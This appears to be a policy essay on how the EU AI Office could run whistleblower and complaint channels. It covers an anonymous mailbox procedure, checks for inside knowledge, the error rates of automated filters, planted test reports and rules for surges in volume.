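The EU's AI Office already has three reporting channels. Insiders can use an anonymous tool, which according to eucrim is open to contractors, shareholders and board members as well as employees. The public uses a form that isn't anonymous. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* is for companies that build products on another developer's model, and they must sign their complaints. The Commission doesn't say on the forms' web pages whether different staff read each one. If one overworked team reads all three, having separate forms wouldn't protect insiders' reports from a flood of public complaints.

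Some people will choose the wrong form. *External Reporting and Follow-up*, the chapter of the EU's whistleblower directive on government channels, sensibly requires staff who receive a misdirected report to forward it promptly and unaltered to the right team. They may not reveal anything that could identify the sender.

The form for the public should also limit the length of answers. *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI* (Brennan, 2026) reports that complaints to Ireland's data protection regulator have surged as people use AI to compile them, and that the regulator has asked for "something short and to the point". A limit built into the form would work better than a request, since people who use a chatbot to write their reports may never read the request.

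AI models may also need a way to submit reports. Two hotlines now let AI agents report other agents, according to Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026). One of them also accepts reports from people, according to a Ukrainian article by Сизов (2026), *Агенти ШІ тепер можуть робити доноси один на одного*. A regulator that wanted reports from models would do better to handle them separately from human reports, reserve a little time for them and require a log, so that a faulty model couldn't delay everyone else's reports.

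### An anonymous mailbox, step by step

The engineer who remembers the missing March test could use the insiders' entrance like this:

1. She opens the mailbox's website on her own computer, over public Wi-Fi, with Tor Browser, which hides her network address. SecureDrop, a drop box that news organisations use, gives sources similar advice and warns them never to use a workplace computer.
2. The site gives her a long random passphrase. It doesn't ask for a name, email address or phone number, and the passphrase is her only way back in.
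3. She answers four short questions: what happened, when, how she knows, and what the office could request from the company without exposing her. The site gives her a date by which a reply will be waiting.
4. A person reads her message and replies. Software may group similar messages or suggest which to read first, but it can't reject any.
5. The reader asks questions in stages, starting with ones that hundreds of employees could answer.
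6. If she wants, she gives a one-time code to a lawyer or support group. They check that she works where she says, then send the office the code and a confirmation, but not her name.
7. The investigator agrees with her what to request before contacting the company.
8. The office closes the report only if a second person agrees, and gives her the reasons through the mailbox.

In step 5, the reader might first ask which tool staff use to reserve time on the test machines. The reader would ask about the March test only after deciding the report was worth pursuing. By then the engineer would have had several exchanges to judge whether she trusted the reader.

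Suppose an outsider has a 10% chance of guessing each answer, and an insider has a 90% chance of knowing it. If the office asked three questions and required three right answers, only one outsider in 1,000 would pass, but 27% of insiders would fail. If it required two, about 3% of outsiders and 97% of insiders would pass. These figures assume that the answers are independent, which they won't quite be, because an insider from another team may know none of them. The office should use the answers to decide what to read first, not to reject anyone.

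Questions that test whether a reporter has inside knowledge have to concern things that aren't public. Law360's *With Data And AI, Whistleblowers Set Off An FCA Tidal Wave* reports that people increasingly use AI to search public data for possible fraud cases, so a detailed and accurate account no longer suggests that its author has worked at the company. Someone who hasn't worked there may still be right, so staff should move the report to a separate intake channel instead of discarding it.

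Vouching is the least tested step. American law gives lawyers a related role, since an initially anonymous whistleblower who wants an SEC award must go through one. In the proposed mailbox, a lawyer's confirmation would move a report up the queue, but the lack of one would never count against it, because many engineers don't know a lawyer they would trust with this.

The office also has to protect itself from what people upload. According to SecureDrop, its software encrypts submissions as they arrive, and journalists never open the decrypted documents on a computer connected to the internet, except for material they publish. A regulator that copied this rule would have to run any sorting software offline too. It should do that anyway, because sending a complaint about OpenAI to a model that OpenAI hosts could expose the complaint to the company.

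### How much arrives in an anonymous box?

The Tow Center's *Categories of Submission* reports that the journalist Barton Gellman's SecureDrop received more than 500 messages between July 2014 and January 2016, or about 25 a month. Fewer than 10% of his contacts sent useful information, and three sent something significant. He took some time to expose one sender who had forged documents and a carefully invented identity. At Gawker, trolls uploaded huge videos in the first few days to clog the system. At *The New Yorker*, more than half of the early submissions were fiction or poetry.

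A small team could handle that. In most newsrooms, four or fewer reporters looked after the box and usually checked it three times a week, according to the Tow Center's *Newsroom Practices*. Some sources wrote once and never returned, so the first message may be all an office gets. That is why step 3 is to ask straight away what the office could request from the company.

These figures predate language models that could write a convincing disclosure, so they are a poor guide to what a regulator should expect now. A journalist at Canada's *Globe and Mail* thought the effort of using SecureDrop kept out people who weren't serious, but a few extra steps wouldn't stop an AI agent. Recent counts from government portals would be more useful. The AI Office's tool has been open since November 2025, and in September 2026 New York's attorney general urged AI workers to use her office's anonymous portal,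 according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026).

### What a filter loses in a month

At the public entrance, where software may set reports aside, the main danger is that nobody notices what it gets wrong. Suppose 2,000 reports arrive in a month and 20 are genuine. The filter keeps 95% of the genuine reports and removes 90% of the rest:

| | Genuine | Noise | Total |
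|---|---|---|---|
| Arrive | 20 | 1,980 | 2,000 |
| Reach a reader | 19 | 198 | 217 |
| Set aside | 1 | 1,782 | 1,783 |

At three hours per check, the staff need 651 hours instead of 6,000, or the work of about four people instead of 37 or 38. If the readers make no mistakes, the confirmed rate rises from 1% to nearly 9%.

Each month, staff could look for the lost report by re-reading a random 5% of the rejected pile, or about 89 reports. They would have a 5% chance of finding it. After a year, the filter would have lost 12 genuine reports, and there would be a 54% chance that staff had found none of them. If the filter became much worse and lost ten genuine reports a month, a month's sample would still miss all ten about 60% of the time.

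A bigger sample doesn't help much. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), it became customary for lawyers searching documents for court cases to sample 2,399 unread documents, which let them estimate the share that were relevant to within two percentage points. The regulator's pile has only 1,783 reports, and an error of two percentage points would be about 36 reports, more than all the genuine ones that arrived that month.

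Sampling works better when mistakes are common. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) is a review of research papers in which a second reader checked 122 of the 591 excluded papers and restored seven. The estimated share of wrong exclusions was 4.5% (range 0.7% to 8.4%), compared with less than 0.06% in the regulator's pile.

The review's sample included at least two papers from every category of exclusion. A regulator could likewise re-read some reports from each category that its filter sets aside. This would be unlikely to recover any given lost report, but it could reveal that the filter was setting aside nearly everything in Portuguese. The person re-reading shouldn't know whether the filter set a report aside, a precaution that Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, consider essential in legal searches. Staff could therefore mix the sample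 with reports that the filter had passed.

### Planting reports with known answers

An office can learn more about its filter by sending it test reports that ought to pass. If it plants 100 and the filter keeps 95, the margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 100) = 0.043

The filter therefore probably keeps between 91% and 99% of reports like these. If it began losing half of them, the staff would know within a month, though they probably wouldn't see the loss in the 5% sample.

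If 95 planted reports reached the readers, checking them would add 285 hours to the 651. Staff could remove them right after the filter, but that would leave the readers untested. Grossman and Cormack point out that losses multiply across stages, so three stages that keep 70%, 80% and 75% of the relevant documents keep only 42% between them. If a filter keeps 95% of genuine reports and a tired reader recognises 80% of those, only 76% get through. A reasonable compromise would be to let about ten planted reports a month reach a reader and remove the rest after the filter. Someone who knows which reports are planted would have to step in before a reader contacted a company about one.

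Airports have used planted tests for years. Software adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, and screeners who miss too many have to retrain. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of these images and judged that 34% looked wrong in some way or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. A screener who learns to recognise the fakes can score well and still miss a real weapon.

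Planted tests may also make readers better at finding rare reports. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only one display out of ten. The students missed fewer Ts when the researchers added 50 displays that each contained a T and told them afterwards where it was. When there were two possible targets, students improved more at finding the one that appeared more often in the extra displays. Looking for letters is very different from reading disclosures, but the result suggests that planting only dramatic reports might not make an office's readers better at recognising dull ones.

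Planted reports are hard to make realistic, and the four-point margin doesn't allow for that. Suppose the planted reports are all clear, but half of real reports are vague. If the filter keeps 95% of clear reports and 70% of vague ones, it will score 95% on the planted reports but keep only 82.5% of real ones. The office could base some planted reports on old genuine ones, with identifying details changed, and ask former whistleblowers to write others. The set should include a pompous letter that doesn't reach a clerk's allegation about an invoice until page three, and a moderator's complaint about link spam on a German wiki.

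Staff would also want separate scores for different kinds of report, but with 20 tests of each kind, the margin of error grows to about ten points. Nobody can write a test for a danger nobody has thought of, so the office should assume its filter does somewhat worse on real reports than on planted ones.

### Rules for when too much arrives

The office should publish limits on waiting times, such as seven days for a person to reply to an insider and 30 days to deal with a report from the public. An automatic acknowledgement shouldn't count as a reply.

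The channel also needs a rule for bringing in extra staff before it breaks those limits. In the earlier table of waiting times, reports took four times as long when arrivals rose from 80% of capacity to 95%, so a sensible trigger would be two consecutive weeks with arrivals above 80% of capacity at any entrance. The extra readers could come from other departments, but they would need training in advance because nobody would have time to train them during a surge.

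If a channel still receives more reports than it can handle, it could follow the EU whistleblower directive's rules for government channels in deciding what to postpone. The directive lets countries allow their authorities to handle serious breaches first during "high inflows" of reports, but the deadline for feedback still applies. Authorities may also close repetitive reports that add nothing meaningful, if they tell the reporter why.

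Finally, the office should publish monthly counts of the reports it received, read and acted on, the age of the oldest unread report, and the results of the planted tests. In the example, the public would learn that 2,000 reports arrived and that staff read 217 in full and re-read 89 of the reports set aside. Publishing the number read could tempt staff to skim, but skimming would probably make them miss more of the planted reports.

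Publishing counts from the insiders' entrance requires more care, because if a monthly table showed a single insider report about a company, its managers might start looking for the author. The office could publish these counts once a year, without company names.

### Is it worth the trouble?

In the example, the public entrance needs 651 hours of work a month. Re-reading 89 rejected reports for ten minutes each adds 15 hours, and ten planted reports add as many as 30. If insiders wrote as often as Gellman's contacts did, checking their messages would take another 75 hours. This work would take nearly five full-time staff, not counting the time to read reports from developers and researchers. An office that gets five reports a week shouldn't build all of this. It could open an anonymous mailbox and a public form, read everything, and add a filter only when waiting times approached the limit.

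People at nine of the ten news organisations in the Tow Center's *Guide to SecureDrop* said that the system was generally valuable, and nearly everyone thought the tedious checking was worthwhile. ProPublica was less enthusiastic, though its staff also valued SecureDrop as a safe way for people they already knew to send files. The guide reports that it hadn't been a particularly successful source of stories there.

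Vouching creates a new way for a whistleblower's name to leak. The lawyer knows who the engineer is, and a hacker or a careless assistant could expose her. The lawyer can vouch for her without seeing her report or keeping a copy of her identity documents, which would limit the damage from a leak. An outside body could also run the vouching, so that investigators were never in a position to ask for names. NASA's *CALLBACK* explains that American aviation regulators chose NASA to run their reporting system because the agency was separate from enforcement. Some risk would remain, particularly if only a few lawyers offered the service and her employer noticed that she had called one.

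People will also pretend to be insiders to get their messages read sooner. If someone sent 1,000 false messages to the insiders' entrance, reading them and their answers at ten minutes each would take staff 167 hours. About 28 would have two of the three answers right, and checking those would take another 84 hours. The office could handle this by borrowing one or two people for a month, though real insiders would wait longer. Former employees with a grudge would do much better on the questions, so the office would still have to investigate their claims. A developer could fill the developers' entrance with trivial reports, but this would mainly delay other developers' reports.

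At this volume, the office could use a simple inbox, hire one more reader and let software reject nothing. One person could spend five minutes on each of the 1,783 rejected reports in about 149 hours. A single inbox would also spare frightened people from choosing among four forms. At 20,000 reports a month, however, this would take about nine more readers, and they might also miss the genuine reports that software rejects. Becker and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists and airport screeners missed more targets when targets were rare, and here only one report in 1,783 is genuine. The office could give the same planted reports to the software and to a reader, and compare how many each misses.

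Even a simple inbox would need staff time reserved for insiders' reports, because a large enough surge of reports from the public can delay them no matter how many people the office employs. It would also need the anonymous mailbox, because extra staff can't question someone who has left no way to be contacted.
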